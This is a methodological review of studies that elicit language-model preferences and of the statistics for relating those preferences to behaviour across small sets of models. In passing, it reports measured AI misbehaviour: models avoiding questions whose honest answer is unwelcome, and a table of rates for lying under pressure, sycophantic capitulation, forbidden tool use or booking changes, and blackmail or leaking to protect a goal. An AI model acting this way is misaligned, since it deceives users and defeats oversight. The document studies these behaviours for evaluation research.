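The neutral options seem to have come with new question templates, which may explain some of the rise to 0.7. A cleaner test would keep the templates the same, force the model to choose a value in every pair, and rank the values using only the pairs where it had chosen one even when a neutral option was available.

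Models may also choose a neutral answer simply because it is on the list. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence against this. On selection problems that had a solution, none of the four models chose "none of the above". When there was no solution, three of the models chose it 56% to 61% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it only 3% of the time. If anything, the models used that option too rarely. But these problems had correct answers, whereas "it depends" may be a stock reply to moral questions. Some models in the study of values gave neutral answers to all or nearly all the abstract questions, and such uniform answers provide little information about their preferences.

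Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the two rankings agree by putting a model's own abstract ranking into its standing instructions and telling it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. This often lowered the correlation, including for all the Claude models. The failure is hard to interpret because applying a strict order of 16 values to a complicated dilemma is itself difficult.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

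Buchanan and Foster treat a single output token as a revealed preference, although picking a portfolio in their experiment has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reserve the term for choices the model has to carry out. Each of their 20 models, from ten providers, wrote its choice on the first line and then had to do the chosen task. These were again written choices, sampled at temperature 1. The researchers randomised the order of the options, and estimated and removed a constant position bias for each model.

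In the first experiment, a model chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. When output lengths were the same, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. A wish to save tokens can't explain this difference, because tedious and creative answers of the same length use the same number of tokens. The difference grew with general capability, but the trend was statistically significant only among models that always reason before answering.

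In the second experiment, the researchers offered models pairs of questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. For the other 20, the researchers let models write about whatever they liked, then composed questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the others. Requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations ranked near the bottom.

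The researchers express preferences on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A model's favourite kind of question typically scored over 600 points higher than its least favourite, so it would choose the favourite about 97% of the time. Questions for which an honest answer would be unwelcome scored 310 points lower, other things being equal, which means odds of about 6 to 1 against them. Obscene questions scored 463 points lower.

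In the third experiment, the options were work tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments. Models tended to favour scientific and technical work over real estate, retail and finance. Their rankings were less alike here than on the questions, with typical rank correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.79. The program stopped each reply after 300 tokens to save money, but the models were not told this before they chose.

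Wang, Lobanova and colleagues describe the avoidance of unwelcome answers as covert sycophancy, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. A model that could answer either of two questions picked the more comfortable one. Nobody tested whether it would dodge the uncomfortable question if a user asked only that, and assistants usually don't get to choose which question to answer.

The "leisure" result is more interesting for prediction, because it connects a forced choice with something the models did unprompted. A grading model labelled 84% of 400 free essays contemplative, and the models then chose questions that invite such writing. But they may have favoured the style of these questions rather than the subject, because language models helped to write them and the models in the study also preferred well-written questions. The preference for contemplation also didn't carry over to every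 setting. Given free time with web access and a programming environment, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

The researchers caution that a preference for a category may really be a preference for something correlated with it. Real estate tasks, for example, might differ from technical ones in length or clarity. The labels are uncertain too. When the 20 models labelled the features of the questions, their agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Estimates based on each model's own labels had a correlation of only 0.64 with estimates based on the majority's labels.

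Wang, Lobanova and colleagues suggest that many of the preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. But the study also had no human comparison group and didn't test models before instruction training, so it can't show where the preferences come from. People avoid tedious work and awkward questions too, so the models may have picked up ordinary human tastes from their training text.

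### Uncovered or manufactured

Researchers can read a forced choice in two ways. It may uncover a tendency that is real but too weak to show in ordinary replies, much as a close comparison shows which of two nearly equal weights is heavier. Or it may manufacture a preference where there was none. A model that has to name an option will name one, and the choice may come from the label, the order, or an association with something else in the prompt. The two readings make different predictions when the researcher changes the question:

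| Change | If the choice uncovers a weak tendency | If the choice manufactures a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Add a neutral option | Many answers become neutral, and the rest lean the same way as before | Many answers become neutral, and the rest lean wherever the format or context pushes them |
| Add a cost to the favoured option | The model accepts a small cost and changes sides as the cost grows | The cost it accepts varies with wording and labels |
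| Move to a new context | The effect is smaller but has the same direction | The effect vanishes or changes direction unpredictably |

Both readings predict many neutral answers, so a high neutrality rate cannot distinguish between them. The few answers that still take a side are more informative. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 3%, option B 1%, and "it depends" 96%. At temperature 0 it will answer "it depends" every time, and its answers will not show the 3 to 1 lean towards A. A hundred sampled replies would contain about four that take a side. The logits show the lean directly, and the researcher can check whether it persists when the labels and wording change. Only the direction of the lean is a fair test, because adding an option can change the odds between the other two, as Buchanan and Foster found with portfolios.

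Mahajan and colleagues recorded written answers at temperature 0, so their results can't show whether the probabilities still favoured one option when the answer was neutral. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did measure the probabilities of the answers, but the preferences belonged to imaginary users whom the models had to simulate. One example describes a user who is either fond of risk or averse to it, and who has no consistent colour preference. The model must choose which of two phone cases the user would take, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The two answers need not be equally probable, but their probabilities should stay the same when the user's attitude to risk changes.

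Across 477 test cases in which the prompt said the user had no colour preference, five open-weight models shifted the probability of an option by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of cases. When the prompt gave the user a definite colour preference, this happened in at most 3.6% of cases. The models had usually understood the statement of indifference and could report it correctly when asked, but the forced choice still produced a preference that the prompt had ruled out.

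These manufactured preferences were also consistent. The probabilities shifted noticeably both with and without the statement of indifference in 1,240 comparisons, and in 1,237 of those the direction was the same. The shift followed an association between risk and bright colours, which the statement did not remove. Preferences can therefore be manufactured even when contradictions are rare.

Adding "indifferent" to the list of answers reduced the shifts in most but not all cases. Gemma 2 27B still shifted by more than 90 percentage points on average on the questions about risk and colour. OLMo 2 32B shifted much less, but its choices about risk also stopped depending on the user's attitude to risk, as they should have. A neutral option can therefore fail to remove a manufactured preference, or can remove a real preference along with the manufactured one.

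The same associations can distort an estimate of risk preference. Ren and colleagues had models choose between a volatile fund and a stable one for users who didn't care about colour. Changing the user from cautious to adventurous raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and the stable fund's was muted, but by only 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. The effect came from three of the five models. A model playing a character may work differently from one answering for itself, so this result is a reason for caution about studies like Buchanan and Foster's but doesn't refute them.

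There is less evidence on whether models will accept a drawback to get what they prefer. The tedium experiment comes closest to testing this, since the longer version of a task takes twice as much output, and models accepted the longer version more readily for creative work. This is consistent with a real tendency to favour creative work. But it assumes that producing more output is a burden to the model, and the researchers acknowledge that output is only a convenient stand-in for effort. None of these experiments measured the strength of a preference by adding drawbacks to a favoured option step by step until the model gave it up.

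Some elicited preferences predicted behaviour in new contexts, while others did not detectably do so. The ranking of donation recipients reappeared in the refusals of all five models, in the same direction each time, as we would expect if it reflected a real tendency. At the least, the models had a stable judgement of how much good each entity does. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman measured fitted a single scale just as convincingly, but had no detectable effect on the quality of the writing. Calling those utilities goals would require evidence that the models work towards the outcomes, which the experiment looked for and did not find.

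## A rank correlation across twelve models

Buchanan and Foster compare models' scores on two of their consistency tests. Reflexivity tests whether a model treats two labels for the same portfolio evenly. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or "independence" for short, tests whether the odds between two portfolios stay steady when a worse third one joins the list. Buchanan and Foster write that the two scores "covary strongly" across models, and suggest that sensitivity to position explains the failures on both tests.

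Buchanan and Foster support this with two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B, that did badly on both tests. They report no correlation coefficient, so the correlations below are new calculations from their published scores.

### Ranking the two scores

Rank 1 is the lowest score. Three models tie at a reflexivity of 0.000, so each gets rank 2, the average of ranks 1, 2 and 3. The last column is the squared difference between a model's two ranks.

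| Model | Reflexivity | Rank | Independence | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 2 | 0.122 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 2 | 0.503 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 2 | 0.802 | 10 | 64 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 4 | 0.322 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 5 | 0.586 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 6 | 0.301 | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 7 | 0.644 | 8 | 1 |
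| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 8 | 0.498 | 5 | 9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 9 | 0.824 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 10 | 0.763 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 11 | 0.327 | 4 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 12 | 0.920 | 12 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 166. Ranking the seven open-weight models separately gives a sum of 14. Spearman's rho is therefore

all twelve models: ρ = 1 − (6 × 166) / (12 × 143) ≈ 0.42

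seven open-weight models: ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (7 × 48) = 0.75

The correlation of 0.75 across seven models is not significant at the 5% level (two-sided), which requires at least 0.786. If the two scores were unrelated, seven models would give a correlation this far from zero about 7% of the time. The correlation across all twelve models is 0.42, well below the threshold of about 0.59 for that sample size. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.81, so the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative relation to a strong positive one.

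A single model can change the result a great deal. Removing Gemma 2 raises the correlation among the open-weight models from 0.75 to 0.94, while removing Gemma 4 lowers it to 0.60. Among the five closed models the correlation is −0.72, mostly because Gemini has the lowest possible reflexivity and the best independence score of the five. Five models are too few to establish a negative relation, and Buchanan and Foster measured most of these models' scores by sampling answers instead of reading logits. Still, the two scores "covary strongly" only among the open-weight models, at best.

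These scores are also much steadier than a score from one question would be, because each averages over many lists of portfolios under one prompt template. Each open-weight model's reflexivity score, for example, includes 170 pairs of identical portfolios. Correlating the logit gaps from a single prompt across the same twelve models would give even weaker evidence.

### How much twelve models can show

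By standard approximations, a study needs about 30 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rank correlation of 0.5. With twelve models the chance is a little over a third, and with seven it is about a fifth. Twelve models give an 80% chance only if the true correlation is about 0.75 or higher.

Low power also inflates the correlations that reach significance. If the true correlation is 0.5, a positive correlation measured across seven models is significant only if it is at least 0.786, which overstates the true value by more than half.

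The twelve models aren't independent either. They come from six developers, with three from Google and two each from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from the same developer are likely to share training data and methods, and some share a tokeniser. The tokens that Buchanan and Foster counted as "A" and "B" have the same IDs in both Llama models, and the same is true of the two Qwen models.

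Suppose the twelve models were six pairs of relatives, and scores within a pair correlated at 0.7 on both measures. If the two measures are unrelated to each other, the effective number of models is roughly

12 / (1 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 8

The loss varies between families. Both Qwen models have a reflexivity close to zero, but Gemma 2 scores 0.797 and Gemma 4 scores 0.000. A cautious alternative is to average the scores for each developer, which leaves six points and a correlation of 0.37. With six points, the correlation must reach 0.886 to be significant.

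Models from different developers can behave alike too. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured this with nine tests of behaviour and twelve entries from six developers. Three models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were included twice, with reasoning on and off. Each test had several conditions, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU, and a rate for each condition, such as how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They predicted each entry's rates by averaging the rates of the other entries, excluding any from the same model.

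These averages correlated with the model's own rates at 0.53 overall, but the figure varied widely between tests:

| Behaviour | Correlation with the average of other models |
|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong exam answer because it carries more points | 0.89 |
| Answering MMLU questions correctly | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 |
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 0.67 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.46 |
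| Passing an airline customer on to a human | 0.38 |
| Favouring some applicants by age, sex or race | 0.31 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die to protect a goal | 0.30 |
| Making a forbidden change to an airline booking | −0.09 |

On the exam test, the models mostly took the bait in the same subjects, so a twelfth model added little information about which subjects those were. On the airline bookings, the other models' results did not help predict a model's results, although the rank correlation of −0.09 is imprecise because it is based on only seven conditions. There is therefore no fixed discount for relatedness, because models can be nearly identical in one behaviour and almost unrelated in another.

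### When noise hides a relation

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between models that would recur in a repeat of the measurement. If the errors in two scores are independent, noise shrinks the correlation between them:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Researchers testing twelve models would probably dismiss it as insignificant.

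Averaging over several prompts helps. If one prompt has reliability r, the average of k comparable prompts has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For eight prompts with a reliability of 0.5 each, this is 4 / 4.5, or about 0.89. The same true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.71. The formula assumes that the prompts' errors are independent. Eight rewordings that all list the cautious option under "A" share an error that averaging does not remove.

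The risk-aversion estimates for the seven open-weight models show how low reliability can be. Buchanan and Foster repeated them with two other wordings of the prompt. The models' order under the original wording correlates at 0.57 with their order under the neutral wording and at 0.14 with their order under the compact one. The neutral and compact orders correlate at −0.04. If the reliability of one wording is the average of these three correlations, about 0.23, even a perfect relation with a perfectly measured behaviour would appear as a correlation of only √0.23, or about 0.48. Reaching a reliability of 0.89 would take around 27 wordings. Three correlations from seven models give only a rough estimate.

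Blandfort and Pawar account for this limit in their scoring. For each model and test, they calculate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the sampling error in the measured rates. They exclude model-test combinations with a reliability below 0.5. Nine more drop out because the model never showed the behaviour in any condition, as when GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool, so there is no order to predict. The three reflexivity scores of 0.000 cause a similar problem, since Spearman's rho ranks these models as tied even if their true biases differ greatly.

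Noise can also inflate a correlation. If both scores come from the same prompts, an odd wording may push both in the same direction. Buchanan and Foster measured reflexivity and independence with the same template and the same letters, so the errors in the two scores may be correlated.

### One set of scores, several correlations

Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, would also have been a reasonable choice for the portfolio scores. For all twelve models it is 0.24. For the seven open-weight models it is 0.28, compared with a Spearman correlation of 0.75. The two correlations for these seven models differ because four of their reflexivity scores lie between 0 and 0.09. Ranking spreads these four scores out, whereas Pearson's correlation depends mostly on the three models with higher scores, one of which is Gemma 2.

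A researcher could defend any of these four figures, and could also choose the wording, which models to exclude, and which of the six consistency scores to pair. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one significant result when no relation exists. Analyses of the same models overlap, so the real chance is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%. There is no sign that Buchanan and Foster searched for a significant pair, but readers can't judge a correlation without knowing how many others the researcher could have reported.

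A rank correlation can depend heavily on the score used to rank the systems. *Models of reference production* (Same, Chen and van Deemter, 2023) tested seven systems that decide whether a text should refer to someone by a pronoun, a name or a description. It ranked them on two collections of Wikipedia introductions and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was −0.11 for accuracy, 0.46 for F1 weighted by how common each form is, and 0.96 for macro-averaged F1, which gives the three forms equal weight.

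In one collection, only 4% of the references were descriptions. A system called UDel got none of them right and still tied for first place by accuracy, but it ranked last by macro-averaged F1. The accuracy scores were also close, with all seven systems between 77.3% and 80.8%. Same and colleagues prefer macro-averaged F1, partly because its rankings agree across the two collections. Its sensitivity to rare forms is a good reason to prefer it, but the agreement is a weaker one, because choosing the score whose rankings agree best overstates how well they would agree in new data.

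### Both scores depend on the size of the logits

Even a reliable correlation between reflexivity and independence would not show that position bias causes both, because both scores also tend to fall when a model's logits are larger. The scale parameter κ, the number of logits per point of portfolio value, varies almost fortyfold among the open-weight models.

Across these seven models, κ has a rank correlation of −0.86 with reflexivity and −0.96 with independence. Both are stronger than the 0.75 between the two scores. A partial correlation estimates what remains between two measures after removing the part that a third can account for:

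(0.75 − 0.86 × 0.96) / √[(1 − 0.86²)(1 − 0.96²)] ≈ −0.56

(The result was calculated from unrounded correlations.) For all twelve models, the partial correlation is about −0.10. Seven models are too few to establish that the remaining relation is negative, but the scale of the logits is enough to explain the positive one. Model size is a weaker candidate explanation. Among the open-weight models, its rank correlations with the two scores are −0.33 and −0.56.

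Buchanan and Foster's training experiments come closer to a causal test, because they compare versions of the same model. As the κ of Llama 3.1 8B rose in training, independence fell by about half, but reflexivity stayed above 0.99. The training also pushed the gap between identical portfolios towards zero, and a gap near zero stays near zero when multiplied. A model with almost no position bias can therefore still be very sensitive to a third option.

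In an earlier version of the training, which aimed mainly at a target level of risk aversion, reflexivity rose from 0.836 to 0.997 while independence fell from 0.920 to 0.587, which appears to contradict a shared cause. But κ also rose, from 0.039 to 0.66. Converted into points of portfolio value, the average effect of adding a third option fell from roughly 4.2 to 1.3, which fits a shared cause quite well. The direction of the result depends on whether the change is measured in logits or in value.

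### Across models or within one model

A correlation across models uses one pair of scores per model and can help show whether models that prefer caution more also act more cautiously. A correlation within a model uses many items and tests whether that model acts more cautiously in the areas where it prefers caution more. The two correlations can have opposite signs, as in this invented example. Each cell gives the logit gap in favour of the cautious option, followed by the share of tasks in which the model acted cautiously.

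| Model | Savings | Insurance | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2, 60% | 0.4, 70% | 0.6, 80% | 0.4, 70% |
| Q | 1, 40% | 2, 50% | 3, 60% | 2, 50% |
| R | 5, 20% | 6, 30% | 7, 40% | 6, 30% |

Within each model, larger gaps go with more cautious behaviour, with a rank correlation of 1. Across the three model averages the correlation is −1, because model R has the largest gaps and acts least cautiously. Pooling all nine cells gives −0.72, which would mislead anyone predicting where a particular model will be cautious. Someone choosing between the models would need the correlation across models, and would be wrong to pick R for its large gaps.

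Portfolio studies and donation studies therefore support different kinds of claims. Slama and colleagues correlated preferences with behaviour within each model, across dozens of possible recipients, so having only five models doesn't weaken their results. But those results don't show whether a model with stronger preferences behaves differently from one with weaker preferences.

Within-model correlations also have a weakness, which Blandfort and Pawar examined. They computed correlations across conditions within one model and asked whether the model's predictions of its own behaviour contain anything specific to that model. When they described a situation and asked the model directly how often it would take some action, its answers correlated with its behaviour at only 0.04. The correlation was 0.22 when they made the model choose in which of two situations it was more likely to take the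 action, and 0.24 when they showed it the exact test items and asked for its own rate.

Much of this modest success was not specific to the model being tested. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" on the same items gave a correlation of 0.28. The average of the other models' answers about themselves correlated with the target model's behaviour at 0.35, higher than its own answers did. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the correlation was 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for that of others.

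They point out that earlier work linking preferences to behaviour lacked a baseline that leaves out the model under test. If a model's preference ranking correlates at 0.6 with its behaviour over 50 items, but another model's ranking predicts that behaviour equally well, the correlation may reflect what AI assistants have in common and is not evidence of a preference peculiar to the first model. The preference may still be real, since two models can share one. Their experiment used models' predictions about themselves, not logit gaps between options, so the size of the shared part still has to be measured for first-token preferences.

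### What ranks preserve

It is still reasonable to use ranks within one model, because multiplying every gap by the same positive number leaves the order of the items unchanged. A researcher can therefore correlate a model's ranking of items with its behaviour without knowing κ, provided the signs and order of the gaps are correct.

Ranking the models by average gap loses this advantage because each model has its own κ, but a score that uses only the sign of each gap keeps it. For example, the share of portfolio pairs in which the position-corrected gap favours the safer portfolio stays the same when a model's logits double. However, such a score ignores the strength of a preference.

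Some orderings of the models also change little when the prompt is reworded. Between any two of the three wordings in the portfolio study, the order of the open-weight models correlates at 0.82 to 0.96 for reflexivity and 0.93 to 0.96 for independence. The correlation between the two scores is 0.75 with the original wording, 0.79 with the compact one and 0.71 with the neutral one. The pattern among these seven models therefore doesn't depend on one phrasing, although repeating the test with the same seven models doesn't make them more representative. Repeating it also doesn't separate position bias from scale, because the order of the models by κ is just as stable, with correlations of 0.89 to 1.

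The top and bottom of a ranking tend to be more stable than the middle. Gemma 4 came last on independence under all three wordings. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.8 took sides less firmly than Claude Haiku 4.5 in both Korean and English. Large differences between models also helped keep the correlation between the two MMLU rankings at 0.993 when the space before the answer moved.

Significance tests are unnecessary if the claim only describes the twelve models tested. But that description would have to include the correlation of 0.42 for all twelve, and suggesting a shared cause goes beyond describing them.

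### A more informative design

About 30 models, each from a different family, would be a sensible minimum for testing whether models that choose safer portfolios also invest more cautiously when they manage an account. Researchers can use other models from the same families to check the result, but counting them as independent cases would make it look more precise than it is.

The researcher could score each model's preference as the share of pairs in which it favours the safer portfolio after correction for position, averaged over at least eight wordings. Comparing the scores from separate halves of the wordings would give an estimate of reliability. The researcher should measure behaviour using tasks with different prompts and no lettered options, because an error shared by both measurements could be mistaken for a relation between preference and action. The tasks should also be repeated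 enough times to estimate the reliability of the behaviour measurement.

The researcher should fix the models, scores, exclusions and correlation coefficient before seeing the results. Blandfort and Pawar chose their settings on one part of the data, wrote down their main claims, and then scored a separate part once. Three of the outcomes they had specified in advance did not replicate. They might have missed this if they had chosen and tested their settings on the same data.

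The analysis should also report how both measures relate to κ and to general capability, as well as the correlation across items within each model. Replacing a model's preferences with another model's would show how much of the within-model correlation is specific to the original model. Even with 30 independent families, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.74, which would be good evidence of a positive relation but not a precise estimate of its strength.

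A training experiment could test the causal claim more directly. Buchanan and Foster have already shown that copies of one model can acquire different levels of risk aversion in lettered choices. A researcher could give such copies an account to manage and see whether the more risk-averse ones invest more cautiously. The copies would share their size, tokeniser and original training, so differences between model families could not explain the result. Keeping κ the same in all of them would also rule out logit size as an explanation.
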